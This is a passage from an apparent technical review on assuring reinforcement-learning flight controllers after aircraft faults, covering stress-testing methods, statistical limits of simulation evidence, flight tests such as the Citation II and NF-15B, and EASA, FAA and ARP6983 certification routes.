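For the second step, Konatala and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to find the most damaging combinations of errors. It evolves these combinations much as Gavra and van Kampen evolved policies. For the lateral controller, it searched for the errors that most worsened roll-rate tracking. The designers then retuned the weight on tracking error for the aircraft with those errors. Performance changed smoothly with small changes in the settings, which makes this kind of tuning more reliable.

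The search covered much smaller changes than those in the simulated fault studies.

| Quantity | Range in the DLR and Delft search | Change in simulated fault studies |
|---|---|---|
| Control effectiveness | 10% either way | 70% to 90% loss |
| Natural damping of pitch motion | 10% either way | 70% loss with a damaged tail |
| Centre of gravity, forwards or backwards | 0.05 m | 0.25 m backwards |
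| Jammed or reversed surface | Not included | Rudder jammed at 15 degrees, elevator reversed |

These ranges are reasonable for their purpose, which was to prepare a healthy aircraft for a flight test. Konatala and colleagues list tolerance of engine failure as a requirement, but they did not verify it or learning in turbulence. They also searched pitch separately from roll and yaw, so the search could not find harmful combinations of errors in pitch with errors in roll or yaw.

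In the single-axis example, the worst case found by a search within 10% would be 90% effectiveness, where the error still dies away at 2.6 per second, compared with 3 on the healthy aircraft. Engineers would not learn from this that the controller fails below 25%. They would learn more by searching, with no preset limit, for the smallest fault that causes a loss of control. Here that is a 75% loss of effectiveness, a margin they can compare with the requirement.

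Unlike a proof, a search can also miss failures within the range it covers. A genetic algorithm builds on damaging cases it has already found, so it may never find a narrow band of failures surrounded by harmless cases. Retuning can create a new weak point while removing the old one, so the search and retuning have to be repeated.

### Adaptive stress testing

Many accidents depend as much on the order of events as on the size of any one event. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely sequence of disturbances that leads to a failure. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to test ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft.

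The method uses reinforcement learning against the controller. At each step, a testing program chooses a disturbance w, such as a gust, a sensor error or the start of a fault. It receives a large reward if the aircraft is lost and a penalty for choosing something improbable. In effect, it tries to maximise

log p(w₁) + log p(w₂) + …

over all the sequences that end in a loss of control, where p is the probability of each disturbance.

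Suppose gusts follow a bell curve. A single gust of six standard deviations lowers this sum of log-likelihoods by 6²/2 = 18 compared with calm air. Four gusts of two standard deviations lower it by only 4 × 2²/2 = 8, which makes that sequence about 22,000 times more likely. If both lead to a crash, the designers should address the four moderate gusts first. Random simulation would seldom produce them at the moments that cause a crash.

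For a damaged aircraft, the testing program could choose when the fault starts. For example, it could jam the rudder during a steep turn, just as a gust arrives and the ailerons are near their limit. A search that varies only the size of the fault would miss this case. But someone still has to add each fault to the simulator and assign it a probability. As with worst-case search, a crash proves that the controller can fail in simulation, but a search that finds no crash provides little evidence that the controller is safe.

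### What failure-free runs show

To estimate how often a controller fails, engineers draw faults and flight conditions at random and count the losses. If each run has a probability p of ending in a loss, the probability of n runs without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives, for large n,

p ≈ 3 / n

If n runs produce no failures, the failure probability is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This limit is 1% for 300 runs and 0.01% for 30,000.

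If one run ends in a loss, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, so the team would need about 47,000 runs to show the same 0.01%. If the team corrects the policy after the loss or retrains it with a new seed, the earlier runs no longer count, because they tested a different policy. A team that picks the best of 27 policies by their test results also needs new runs of the chosen policy, since some of its success may be luck.

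The simulated faults must also occur in realistic proportions. Suppose jams make up 1% of real faults but only 0.1% of simulated ones, so about 30 of 30,000 runs involve a jam. If the aircraft kept control in every run, the full set would suggest that it loses control in fewer than about 0.01% of faults. But with only 30 jams tested, the team could say only that it loses control in fewer than about 10% of jams. Jams alone could then cause a loss of control in one real fault in 1,000, ten times the overall figure. Testing each kind of fault separately avoids this problem, but the team still needs to know how common each kind is.

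### Why testing can't show one in a billion

The same rule applies to flying hours. To show a failure rate below one in a billion per hour, engineers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure. That would take one aircraft about 340,000 years of continuous flight. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft from the section on requirements, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument for flight-critical software in 1993. In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in a different way. They showed that, without other evidence, a system that has run for some time without failing has only about an even chance of running for as long again. A thousand failure-free hours therefore provide very little evidence about how the system will perform over the next billion.

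Faster computers make it practical to test for billions of hours in simulation, but not in real flight. A thousand computers, each simulating flight 1,000 times faster than real time, would complete 3 billion hours in about four months. This would give a failure rate for the simulated aircraft. To apply that rate to the real aircraft, engineers would have to show that the simulator leaves out nothing that causes a loss even once in a billion hours.

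### Faults missing from the simulator

Engineers can make the target more manageable by testing only what happens after a fault. Suppose faults that need the learned controller occur once in 100,000 flight hours. To keep losses of control below one in a billion hours, the controller may lose the aircraft after at most one fault in 10,000:

(1 / 100,000) × (1 / 10,000) = 1 / 1,000,000,000

By the 3/n rule, it takes about 30,000 failure-free runs to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 runs. At 30 seconds each, that is 250 hours of simulated flight, which a research team can easily run.

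But this calculation assumes that every real fault belongs to the simulated set. If a share q does not, the loss rate is

fault rate × [ (1 − q) × (loss probability inside the set) + q × (loss probability outside it) ]

Suppose 1% of real faults lie outside the set and all of them end in a loss. They contribute 0.01 / 100,000, or one loss in 10 million hours. This rate is 100 times the target and equals the total that the overall safety aim allows for accidents from all of an aircraft's systems. Running 30 million simulations instead of 30,000 would not change this contribution, because it would reduce only the first term in the brackets.

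Assuming every missing fault is fatal is pessimistic. The table shows how much missing faults contribute, as a multiple of the target, if the controller survives some of them.

| Share of real faults outside the simulated set | All are lost | One in 10 is lost | One in 100 is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

A team could try to estimate the share of faults missing from the simulated set by checking service records against it. If the set includes all of the last 300 recorded faults, the missing share is probably below 1%. At one fault in 100,000 hours, collecting 300 takes 30 million flight hours, or ten years for the fleet of 1,000 aircraft. Showing that the share is below 0.01% would take 30,000 recorded faults, or 3 billion flight hours. So even after dividing the problem into faults and responses, the team still needs the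 impossible test, now to check the list of faults.

Nor can the team easily measure how often the controller survives the missing faults, because held-out faults are not a sample of them.

The same calculation applies to a conventional controller, so it doesn't count against learning in particular. It suggests that once a controller has passed some tens of thousands of runs, engineers would gain more by looking for kinds of fault the simulations leave out than by running more simulations.

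### Bounds for new environments

Some statistical methods promise good performance in environments that the policy has never met. One is PAC-Bayes, which Anirudha Majumdar and colleagues have applied to robots. It treats training as choosing a probability distribution over policies. With probability 1 − δ, a common version guarantees that

failure rate in new environments ≤ failure rate in training + √[ (KL + ln(2√N / δ)) / (2N) ]

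N is the number of training environments, and KL measures how far training moved the distribution from one fixed in advance. With 10,000 environments, a KL of 10 and δ at 5%, the added term is about 3%. A tighter version gives about 0.2% if there were no failures in training. By comparison, 10,000 fresh failure-free test runs would give 0.03%. PAC-Bayes is most useful when test environments are scarce, because it gets a guarantee from the training data. The guarantee applies to a policy drawn at random from the trained distribution, so a team that chooses a single policy itself needs a separate argument.

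Conformal prediction sets a limit on a measured quantity, such as the largest bank error in a flight. Engineers run 999 simulations, sort the results and take the 990th smallest. The next flight has at least a 99% chance of staying within that value, whatever the shape of the distribution. To reach 99.99%, they would need at least 9,999 runs. The guarantee is an average over all flights, so a controller could meet it and still fail after every jam if jams occur in fewer than 1% of flights.

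Both methods assume that the new environment comes from the same source as the old ones. PAC-Bayes requires independent draws from one distribution. Conformal prediction needs only exchangeability, which means that the new flight could equally well have appeared anywhere in the sequence of earlier ones. The new environment must therefore be another draw from the simulator, such as an aileron loss of 63% after training on 62% and 64%. Neither guarantee covers a fault that the simulator can't produce, so the representativeness of the data matters as much as the bound. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the agency's research project on approving machine learning, which studied the two together.

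Some extensions allow the real distribution to differ from the simulated one by a stated amount, which has to come from a source other than the simulator. If up to 1% of real faults can fall outside the simulated set and the rest match it, the limit on the failure rate after a fault rises by up to one percentage point. A limit of 0.01% from 30,000 runs becomes about 1%, the same hundredfold increase as before.

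## What flight tests have shown

A real aircraft has delays, noise and aerodynamic effects that are missing from the simulator, so flying a controller can reveal problems that proofs and simulations miss. But flights are short, expensive and few. When people are on board, engineers rarely break anything on purpose. They usually fly a healthy aircraft, or use software to imitate a fault that the pilot can switch off.

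### From simulation to flight

*Flight Testing Advanced Control Functions on a Passenger Aircraft* (Weiser, Milz and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) prepare new controllers for a Cessna Citation II, which Delft University of Technology and the Netherlands Aerospace Centre operate jointly. The researchers work in steps, replacing one more simulated part with a real one each time.

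| Step | What runs | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Model in the loop | The controller design and a simulated aircraft, on a desktop computer | Poor tuning, or instability in the model |
| Software in the loop | The same simulation, with the design converted to C code | Mistakes in the conversion |
| Processor in the loop | The code on the flight computer or a similar machine, with an aircraft simulated in real time | Calculations that take too long, and faulty connections between programs |
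| Ground test | The flight computer, connected to the parked aircraft's sensors and control surfaces | Crossed wires, reversed signs, and jolts when the controller switches on |
| Flight with a safety pilot | The whole aircraft | The effects of real noise, delays and aerodynamics |

Weiser and colleagues call the ground test "hardware in the loop", but some of their co-workers use that term for the step before it.

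In the ground test, an engineer moves the vane that measures angle of attack by hand and checks that the elevator responds in the right direction. This catches a reversed wire, but a parked aircraft doesn't pitch when its elevator moves, so the test can't show how the controller and aircraft behave together. The test shows even less about a controller that learns in flight, because that controller has to estimate the sign of the elevator's effect from the aircraft's motion and has no estimate to check before take-off. A conventional controller has the sign built in, so engineers can check it on the ground.

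Engineers can add simulated faults to the first three steps. In flight, the safety pilot limits the risk. The Citation keeps its mechanical links between the pilots' controls and the control surfaces, and the experimental system moves the surfaces through the autopilot's motors, which have limited power. If the experimental controller gives bad commands, the pilot takes over an aircraft with no real faults.

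### The Citation II campaign

DLR and Delft researchers flew an online learning controller on this aircraft in November 2022 and in August and December 2023. *Flight Testing Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* (Konatala, Milz and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the first such demonstration on an aircraft in the large-aeroplane certification category. The controller estimated an incremental model in flight and used it to reduce the predicted future tracking error. It started with no model of the aircraft and no prior training, and the team erased what it had learned after each trial.

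The controller had to follow an automatically generated pitch rate or roll rate, handling one axis at a time, at speeds of 91 to 106 metres a second and altitudes of 2,000 to 3,650 metres. A sample test card allows 110 seconds for a pitch trial and 140 for a roll trial. If every trial was that long, the campaign totalled about 80 minutes of flying.

Konatala and colleagues list 36 trials, 10 in pitch and 26 in roll. They mark 29 as meeting the specification and 7 as missing it.

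| Campaign | Trials | Missed the specification | What happened in the missed trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 8 | 4 | Two pitch trials had inverted model parameters, and two roll trials failed after the aircraft left level flight |
| August 2023 | 13 | 1 | Roll training stopped before the parameters had settled |
| December 2023 | 15 | 2 | The flaps went to 40 degrees and back during the trial |

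The trials were graded generously. The first trial counts as meeting the specification even though its response oscillated and the researchers describe the third trial as their first success. Two of the December trials that passed were initial checks.

"No prior model" also needs qualification. The researchers chose the learning settings using a detailed simulation of the Citation, including a worst-case search, and used test movements that had already worked on the aircraft. Although the controller contained no model of the Citation, its settings were tuned to a simulated one, and an unlisted fault might need different settings.

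### Why the early trials failed

In the first ten trials, the controller learned in separate stages. In a pitch trial, the elevator moved back and forth in a set pattern for 20 seconds while the software estimated the incremental model. The software then froze the model, spent 40 seconds training the controller, and froze the controller too before the final test.

In two of the November trials, the frozen model had the wrong sign for the elevator's effect. The controller moved the elevator in the wrong direction, and the aircraft entered an abnormal flight condition. The bad model also corrupted the estimate of future cost, which had the form

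V = xᵀ · P · x

where x holds the aircraft's motion and the commanded motion, and P is a table of learned numbers. V should be positive for every x except zero. With the wrong signs in the model, P lost this property, so the software could rate some errors as better than none.

Sensor noise and delays are a likely cause. The software updated the model 1,000 times a second. If the pitch rate is changing by 5 degrees per second each second, it changes by only 0.005 degrees per second between updates, which noise can easily hide. The readings were also delayed by different amounts, about 15 milliseconds for the rotation rates and about 100 milliseconds for the angle of attack.

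The model's short memory probably made this worse. At the nominal settings, a measurement kept less than 2% of its weight after one second.

Roll was harder because the Citation gradually rolls away from level flight without correction. In November the aileron test pattern pushed the aircraft off level, and the error had become too large by the time the controller acted. The team switched to a symmetrical pattern and shortened the learning stages, but the next roll trial failed because the training was too short.

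From the eleventh trial on, the model and controller learned continuously. Five of the first ten trials missed the specification, but only two of the remaining 26 did. Some of the improvement may come from the team's growing experience, since they changed the test pattern at about the same time. Konatala and colleagues found that the continuously learning controller could fly the aircraft despite errors in the estimated control effectiveness. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the controller could recover if the estimate had the wrong sign after a fault.

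Konatala and colleagues had planned to run the flight code against a simulated aircraft in real time, but they had no aircraft model that could connect to the flight computer's software, so they went from software simulation to the ground test and then to flight. The real-time simulation could have exposed timing problems, but it might not have exposed the wrong signs, because the team also lacked accurate sensor models.

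Engineers had a display that compared the incremental model's predictions with the measured motion. It served as a residual monitor, and they decided whether to step in if the model deteriorated.

### Flaps and landing gear as substitutes for faults

The team tested adaptation by extending the flaps or landing gear without signaling the change to the controller. In some trials, the pilots set the new configuration and steadied the aircraft before the controller started learning. In six of the December trials, they changed the configuration while the controller was flying.

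| Change | Set before learning began | Changed during learning |
|---|---|---|
| Landing gear down | 2 of 2 met the specification | 1 of 1 |
| Flaps at 15 degrees | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Flaps at 40 degrees | 2 of 2, with slight oscillation | 0 of 2 |

The controller could learn to fly with the flaps at 40 degrees, but it did not meet the specification when they moved there and back during a trial. A fault in flight is more like a change during a trial. The flap angle may not be the only cause, because the two sequences that reached 40 degrees had four flap movements each, compared with two in the sequences that stopped at 15 degrees. The four successes with the smaller changes are also weak evidence, because they are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 53%.

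In one successful trial, the flaps went to 15 degrees after about 60 seconds and back at 100 seconds, with no visible effect on roll-rate tracking. The controller may have adapted, or 15 degrees of flap may hardly affect roll control on this aircraft. The learned numbers in P differed between configurations, most of all with the flaps at 40 degrees, so the controller was changing, but the changes may not have been necessary. The team could test this by freezing the controller after it has learned with the flaps up, then extending the flaps. If tracking stayed just as good, the flaps would be a poor test of adaptation.

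A configuration change can be as dangerous as a fault, depending on how much and how quickly it alters the aircraft. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* mentions an aeroplane lost in 1984 when its wings changed sweep angle without the matching transfer of fuel, which made it too unstable for its control system.

By that measure, the Citation tests were mild. Flaps take seconds to extend and do so on both wings, so they don't produce the steady roll that a jammed aileron would. Every control surface kept working. The manufacturer designed the aircraft to fly in all these configurations, and the pilots could reverse any change. The tests are evidence that the controller can follow a moderate, gradual change in aerodynamics, but they provide very little evidence of how it would handle a jam, a reversed surface or lost control travel.

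The researchers did not verify four of the 15 requirements, which covered engine failure, learning in turbulence, the quality of the response (such as overshoot and steady error), and how the aircraft would feel to a pilot. The controller did not control attitude directly, and it left the aircraft at a slightly different angle after a manoeuvre. Konatala and colleagues propose future flight tests with engine failures and stuck surfaces. They argue that a controller with no prior model could in theory tolerate any failure that leaves the aircraft controllable and its motion measurable. Their argument does not account for time, since the controller must also learn before the aircraft becomes unrecoverable.

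### Injected faults on NASA's F-15

Between 2006 and 2008, NASA flew a full-size aircraft with a learning controller and injected faults into it. The aircraft was a modified F-15 fighter with small extra wings, called canards, ahead of the main wing. A conventional controller calculated the surface movements from a simplified model of the aircraft, and three small neural networks added corrections for pitch, roll and yaw. The networks changed their parameters in flight whenever the tracking error was large enough. They did not use reinforcement learning, but they also had to adapt to a fault without information identifying it.

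The networks had no earlier training on the faults, but the engineers had chosen and simulated those faults in advance. They had also given the networks connections between axes that could help to correct the faults.

The pilots could take over at any time, and the flight-critical computers had their own limits and safety monitors. Software produced both faults, so the aircraft itself was sound. According to Bosworth's summary of the project, the only safety disengagements followed very aggressive pilot inputs.

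One fault froze the left stabilator, half of the all-moving horizontal tail. Because each half helps control both pitch and roll, a pitch command produced only half the expected pitching moment and a good deal of roll. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes report in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* that two pilots rated the healthy aircraft 2 or 3 in formation flight, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

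On the first attempt with the frozen stabilator and no adaptation, one pilot gave scores of 6 and 5 for two parts of the task and called the aircraft "real unpredictable in pitch". The test ended before the pilot could try the task with the networks on. On a later day, the same pilot flew the same fault without the networks and gave both parts a better score of 3. The pilot had learned to fly the damaged aircraft. If the second flight had used the networks, it would have been easy to credit them with the improvement.

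With the networks on, pitch control generally improved, but the ratings did not improve consistently. The networks also introduced a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's own corrections keep the aircraft rocking. The pilot and the networks were both adapting to the same fault. During formation flying, the pilot unconsciously moved the stick diagonally to cancel the unwanted roll, so pitch and roll changed together. This may have affected how the networks adjusted their parameters, and it resembles the excitation problem in online learning.

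The tests used the stabilator at three angles, up to 4 degrees from its normal position, and the ratings were no worse at the larger angles. After the other surfaces had rebalanced the aircraft, small movements felt the same in all three cases. The larger angles left those surfaces closer to their limits, so a full-stick roll was more likely to reach those limits. Formation flying needs only small corrections, so it would not have shown this difference.

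The other fault made the aircraft less stable in pitch by changing how the canards responded to angle of attack. Bosworth measured how much of their effect the stabilators could lose before the aircraft became unstable without the networks. The limit was about 46% at the mildest of five fault settings and about 7% at the most severe.

The networks worked better on this fault. They increased the stability margins and brought the aircraft's response closer to the intended one, although their parameters kept changing as long as the pilot kept manoeuvring. But when Bosworth wrote the report, the pilots had flown with the networks only up to the second most severe setting. Even without the networks, the aircraft at that setting could still have lost about 18% of stabilator effect before becoming unstable, so these flights don't show that the networks could save an unflyable aircraft. The real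 F-15 was also more stable than its model, so the fault was milder than the engineers had intended.

*Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, a follow-up study by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, describes the earlier flight results as promising for destabilising damage but showing little or no benefit for failed control surfaces. According to *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026), NASA began a new project in 2009 that aimed to make adaptive controllers easier to understand and validate.

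The F-15 results are a warning for reinforcement learning. Adaptation reduced one error but created another, which appeared only with a human pilot in the loop. The Citation trials used automatic commands, so they could not have revealed such a problem.

### Drones with real damage

Researchers can test physical damage on drones because nobody is on board. A remote pilot may be able to take over, but the drone will still be damaged, whereas the F-15's pilots had a working aircraft when they took over.

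The best-known flights with lost rotors, including those of Sun and colleagues, used conventional controllers designed for that failure. Habib and colleagues' learned policy hovered with a propeller missing only in simulation.

Real flights of learned policies have tested other kinds of change. The quadcopters in *One Net to Rule Them All* differed in size but had no faults, so the change was closer to the Citation's flap tests than to the loss of a rotor.

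In 2008 Rockwell Collins, an avionics company working for the US defence research agency DARPA, flew an unmanned scale model of an F/A-18 fighter that shed about 60% of its right wing in flight and then landed automatically. The controller was adaptive but did not use reinforcement learning, and the engineers had chosen the damage beforehand. The flight is therefore strong evidence that an aircraft can remain controllable after losing much of a wing, but much weaker evidence that a controller could handle damage its designers had not considered.

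### Learned controllers in military aircraft

The best-known flights of learned controllers on full-size aircraft have been military. In a DARPA programme in 2023, machine-learning agents flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A but did not have to take over during the dogfights. In 2025 Saab let Centaur, an air-combat agent from the defence company Helsing, fly a Gripen E fighter, also with a pilot on board.

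Both programmes tested air combat, not recovery from faults. Unlike the policies in most fault studies, a combat agent chooses manoeuvres, and the aircraft's conventional flight-control system works out how to move the surfaces. If an aileron jammed, that system would have to respond first. A successful dogfight therefore provides little evidence about whether a learned inner loop could fly a damaged aircraft.

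The X-62A would be a good aircraft for testing reinforcement-learning controllers under faults they weren't trained on. Engineers can program it to respond like a different aircraft, so they could make it behave as if it were damaged and still let the pilot return to normal controls. Singletary and colleagues used it for their 2024 flights, but those flights included no faults.

Some flight tests that combine learning and faults are in preparation. A presentation by Lockheed Martin (2026) describes the plans of AVT-419, a research group studying how to divide control among an aircraft's surfaces. The group intends to build and fly a small demonstrator, and its topics include machine learning and shifting control away from a failed surface. It expects to report in 2029.

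## Certification rules and the assurance case

Every learned controller that flew a full-size aircraft in the tests above had a pilot on board who could switch it off, but an airline can't rely on that safeguard. Before an aircraft with a learned controller can carry passengers, its manufacturer has to persuade a regulator that the aircraft is safe with the controller running. Regulators have a well-tried method for approving flight software, but it relies on detailed written requirements, which a learned policy doesn't have.

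### The ordinary route to approval

The process begins with a functional hazard assessment, long before anyone writes code. Engineers list the aircraft's functions and work out what would happen if each one failed or malfunctioned. The results determine the software's development assurance level (DAL), which runs from A, where an error could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. The Air Current, an aviation news service, lists the main standards: ARP4761 for the safety assessment, ARP4754 for developing the aircraft's systems, and DO-178 for the software.

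Software that moves the ailerons will usually be DAL A. Its route through DO-178C, the current version, looks roughly like this (the numbers are invented):

1. Engineers write a high-level requirement, such as "the aircraft shall come within 2 degrees of the commanded bank angle in 5 seconds".
2. They break it into low-level requirements that a programmer can work from, such as "the aileron command shall be 1.2 times the roll error minus 0.4 times the roll rate, up to 20 degrees either way".
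3. A programmer writes the code.
4. Reviewers trace the links in both directions. Every requirement must lead to code, and all the code must serve a requirement.
5. Testers write tests from the requirements, run them, and measure how much of the code the tests exercised.

The last step is strict at DAL A, where the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the code changes the gain when the flaps are down and the airspeed is below 80 metres a second, this takes three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the first true and one with only the second true. If the tests never reach a piece of code, either a test is missing or the code does something that nobody asked for.

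Regulators accept conventional flight software because its requirements are written down and engineers can trace anything it does to one of them. Conventional software has no measured rate of one failure in a billion hours, so it would be unfair to fault learned controllers for lacking one.

### The gap in traceability

Dally and van Kampen's inner-loop policy has about 5,000 weights. The program that multiplies and adds them is short, and engineers could show that it complies with DO-178C without much trouble. But the same program could run a good policy or a disastrous one depending on the weights, and engineers cannot trace the value of any weight to a requirement.

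Test coverage also becomes meaningless for neural networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage.

Step 2, the low-level requirements, is missing. The reward and the simulator take their place, so engineers could try tracing requirements to those instead. This works only partly. EASA's guidance on failed controls limits bank to 90 degrees just after the failure, but in Dally and van Kampen's reward, extra roll error beyond 30 degrees adds no further penalty, so nothing in the reward marks that limit.

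However, a sound reward doesn't guarantee a sound policy. Only about a quarter of Dally and van Kampen's training runs succeeded, even though they all used the same reward and simulator. By contrast, two competent programmers working from the same low-level requirement would write controllers that behave alike.

Engineers can also treat the finished network as the specification and check that the flight computer reproduces its outputs. That catches copying errors, but it doesn't show that the weights were right.

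### EASA's guidance and rulemaking

EASA (2026) acknowledges, in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, that the behaviour of a learned system may be hard to describe fully by passing requirements down from the aircraft to its parts. The agency has so far responded with a series of concept papers, which are not law. The second, Issue 02 (2024), sets objectives that EASA can apply to individual projects until formal rules exist. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only models trained offline by supervised learning, in which each training example comes with the correct answer, and will not accept machine learning in DAL A or B items.

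In June 2026 EASA released Proposed Issue 03, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning (EASA, 2026). It also covers advanced automation, where the person responsible may be remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August, and on 5 December EASA still listed it as proposed.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog essay about the new paper's opening chapters, describes how the paper tries to fill the gap in traceability. Engineers declare the system's operational domain, which is the set of conditions it can handle. They then show that an output occurred inside this domain, instead of tracing the output to a rule. EASA calls this a "proxy" for traceability.

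The declared domain is a weak proxy when it comes to faults. If the declaration covers speed, altitude and weather but not the condition of the rudder, an aircraft with a jammed rudder counts as inside the domain, even if the policy never trained on anything like it. If the declaration does cover the control surfaces, an unlisted fault puts the aircraft outside the domain, as it does with the coverage in ASTM's standard.

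According to the essay, EASA could also lower a system's required assurance level by one step if the system makes operations safer overall. The reduction does not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions, which include loss of attitude control, so a controller whose failure could cause that loss would not qualify, even if it saves damaged aircraft.

Another proposal is to gather experience in "shadow operations", which usually means that the software receives real data while something else flies the aircraft. This would suit an advisory system, but for a flight controller it leaves out the feedback, because the aircraft never responds to the policy's commands. Even if the policy's rudder commands looked sensible after a fault, they would not show that the aircraft would have stayed under control.

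Binding rules are further behind. On 10 November 2025 EASA published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, partly to bring aviation into line with the European Union's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow later. The comment period closed in March 2026. EASA had not responded to the comments by September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, and had yet to publish a second proposal, which will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

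### The joint standard

Manufacturers also need an equivalent of DO-178C for machine learning. A joint committee of two standards organisations, SAE International and EUROCAE, has been working since 2019 on such a standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The committee's August 2025 presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, gave June 2026 as the target for publication, with about 1,800 comments from the first ballot still to work through. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December.

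The first version of the standard will not cover reinforcement-learning flight controllers. According to the presentation, it applies only to models that are trained by supervised learning and then frozen, and only up to DAL C. This excludes a fixed policy that controls attitude, because of both its training method and its criticality. It also excludes online learners because they change in flight. The committee plans to add reinforcement learning in the second version, and a report on what the standard would need for that is due on 30 June 2027.

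A manufacturer might get around the first exclusion by training a teacher policy with reinforcement learning, recording its commands, and training a second network to copy them. The transformer controller for fixed-wing drones also learned by copying a teacher policy's commands. Copying known answers is supervised learning, so the second network, which would fly the aircraft, might meet the wording of the standard. But the recorded commands are correct only if the teacher was right, so someone would still have to justify the teacher. The DAL C ceiling would also still apply.

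### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects before it writes general guidance. An applicant proposes how to show that a new kind of system complies, and the FAA and the applicant agree on the method in a document called an issue paper.

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early example from Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works. A small neural network recommends cruising altitudes, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computing. Collins chose this function because the risk is low, since it is DAL D and the pilot makes the decision. The company gave the FAA a description of the network, the conditions for its use, the training data and the test results, and the FAA approved the method of compliance.

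The example doesn't apply easily to flight control. The older algorithm can, at least in principle, supply a reference answer for the network's recommendation, but nobody has a list of correct elevator commands for an aircraft with unknown damage.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in operation. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that the first approvals will go to learned systems, starting with less critical functions. The roadmap favours gaining experience on experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights. A fault-tolerant policy on a cargo drone would fit that plan far better than one on an airliner.

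In June 2026 the FAA released a research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, which lists autonomous flight control as a promising use of AI. It recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes, and more research on real-time monitoring. The research ended in September 2024, so the report doesn't cover the two years of guidance and drafting that followed.

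A team seeking approval for a learned flight controller today would therefore have to negotiate it with the regulator. The team could ask the regulator to trust the controller itself, or only the protection around the controller.

### Earning credit through learning assurance

Learning assurance is EASA's name for the evidence a developer must provide that it found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the learned component performs at a stated level on new data. EASA wrote most of its objectives with supervised learning in mind, and some change a good deal for a reinforcement-learning policy.

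| Objective | Supervised model | Reinforcement-learning flight controller |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and representative data | Check the dataset before training | The policy's actions decide which states it visits, so the data differ from seed to seed |
| Correct labels | Compare them with known answers | There are no labels, so review the reward |
| Performance on independent data | Score each example separately | Fly whole flights, because one bad command affects everything after it |
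| A measured limit on errors in new cases | Draw new examples from the same source | Draw new faults from the same simulator |
| Same behaviour on the flight computer | Compare the outputs | Compare the outputs, and check delays with the aircraft model responding |

Even keeping the training data would require developers to change their usual practice. Dally and van Kampen's program stored only the last 50,000 of its million training steps, so an auditor could not have reconstructed the data the policy learned from.

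The case for this approach is that a safety assessment can count only components that have certification credit. Suppose a backup controller can handle rudder jams up to 10 degrees and the learned policy can handle jams up to 15. Without credit for the policy, the manufacturer can claim only 10 degrees. If surviving more faults is the reason for using reinforcement learning, the policy will eventually need some credit of its own.

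DO-178C relies on evidence of careful work. A team that documents its simulator, reward, training runs and tests can offer the same kind of evidence, along with results from thousands of simulated failures, which few conventional programs go through.

This evidence is limited for unseen faults because the bound on errors in new cases doesn't cover faults missing from the simulator. With good records, investigators could find out afterwards that the fault was missing, which would be useful for later aircraft.

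### Certifying only the protection

The alternative is to give the policy no credit in the safety assessment, which then assumes that the policy may send any command at any time. The manufacturer certifies a conventional monitor, switch and backup controller to contain the policy. *Towards a Standardized Reinforcement Learning Framework for AAM Contingency Management*, a 2023 framework for air taxis and similar aircraft, applies a related principle by restricting its learned policy to a fixed set of manoeuvres that engineers have already assured to a high level.

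With this approach, the monitor and backup can go through DO-178C at DAL A, with requirements that people can read. The team can also retrain the policy whenever it likes, and the approval should not depend on what changed inside the network as long as the protection stays the same and still covers every possible command. A regulator could accept this approach sooner than the other.

ARP4754 has rules for sharing a catastrophic function between independent parts. If the catastrophe requires both parts to fail and one part is DAL A, the other may be as low as DAL C. DAL C is the highest level the draft ED-324 allows, so a strong backup might one day bring a learned policy within the standard's scope. But for now, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not allow a lower level merely because the learned component is one part of a larger system.

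"No credit" is also a demanding assumption, because the protection has to cope with the worst command the policy could send. In the single-axis example from the section on failures, if the pitch error starts at 3 degrees and the policy applies full elevator in the wrong direction, the healthy aircraft reaches the point of no return in 0.62 seconds. With 10% of elevator effectiveness left, the aircraft reaches it in 0.13 seconds. A monitor that needs half a second to confirm a problem would protect the healthy aircraft but act too late to save the impaired one.

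The ARP4754 rule also depends on independence, which engineers normally assess by checking whether two parts share hardware, code or a development team. But a policy and a backup may share none of these and still fail together after an unseen fault, if both were designed for the healthy aircraft.

### Grading applications by risk

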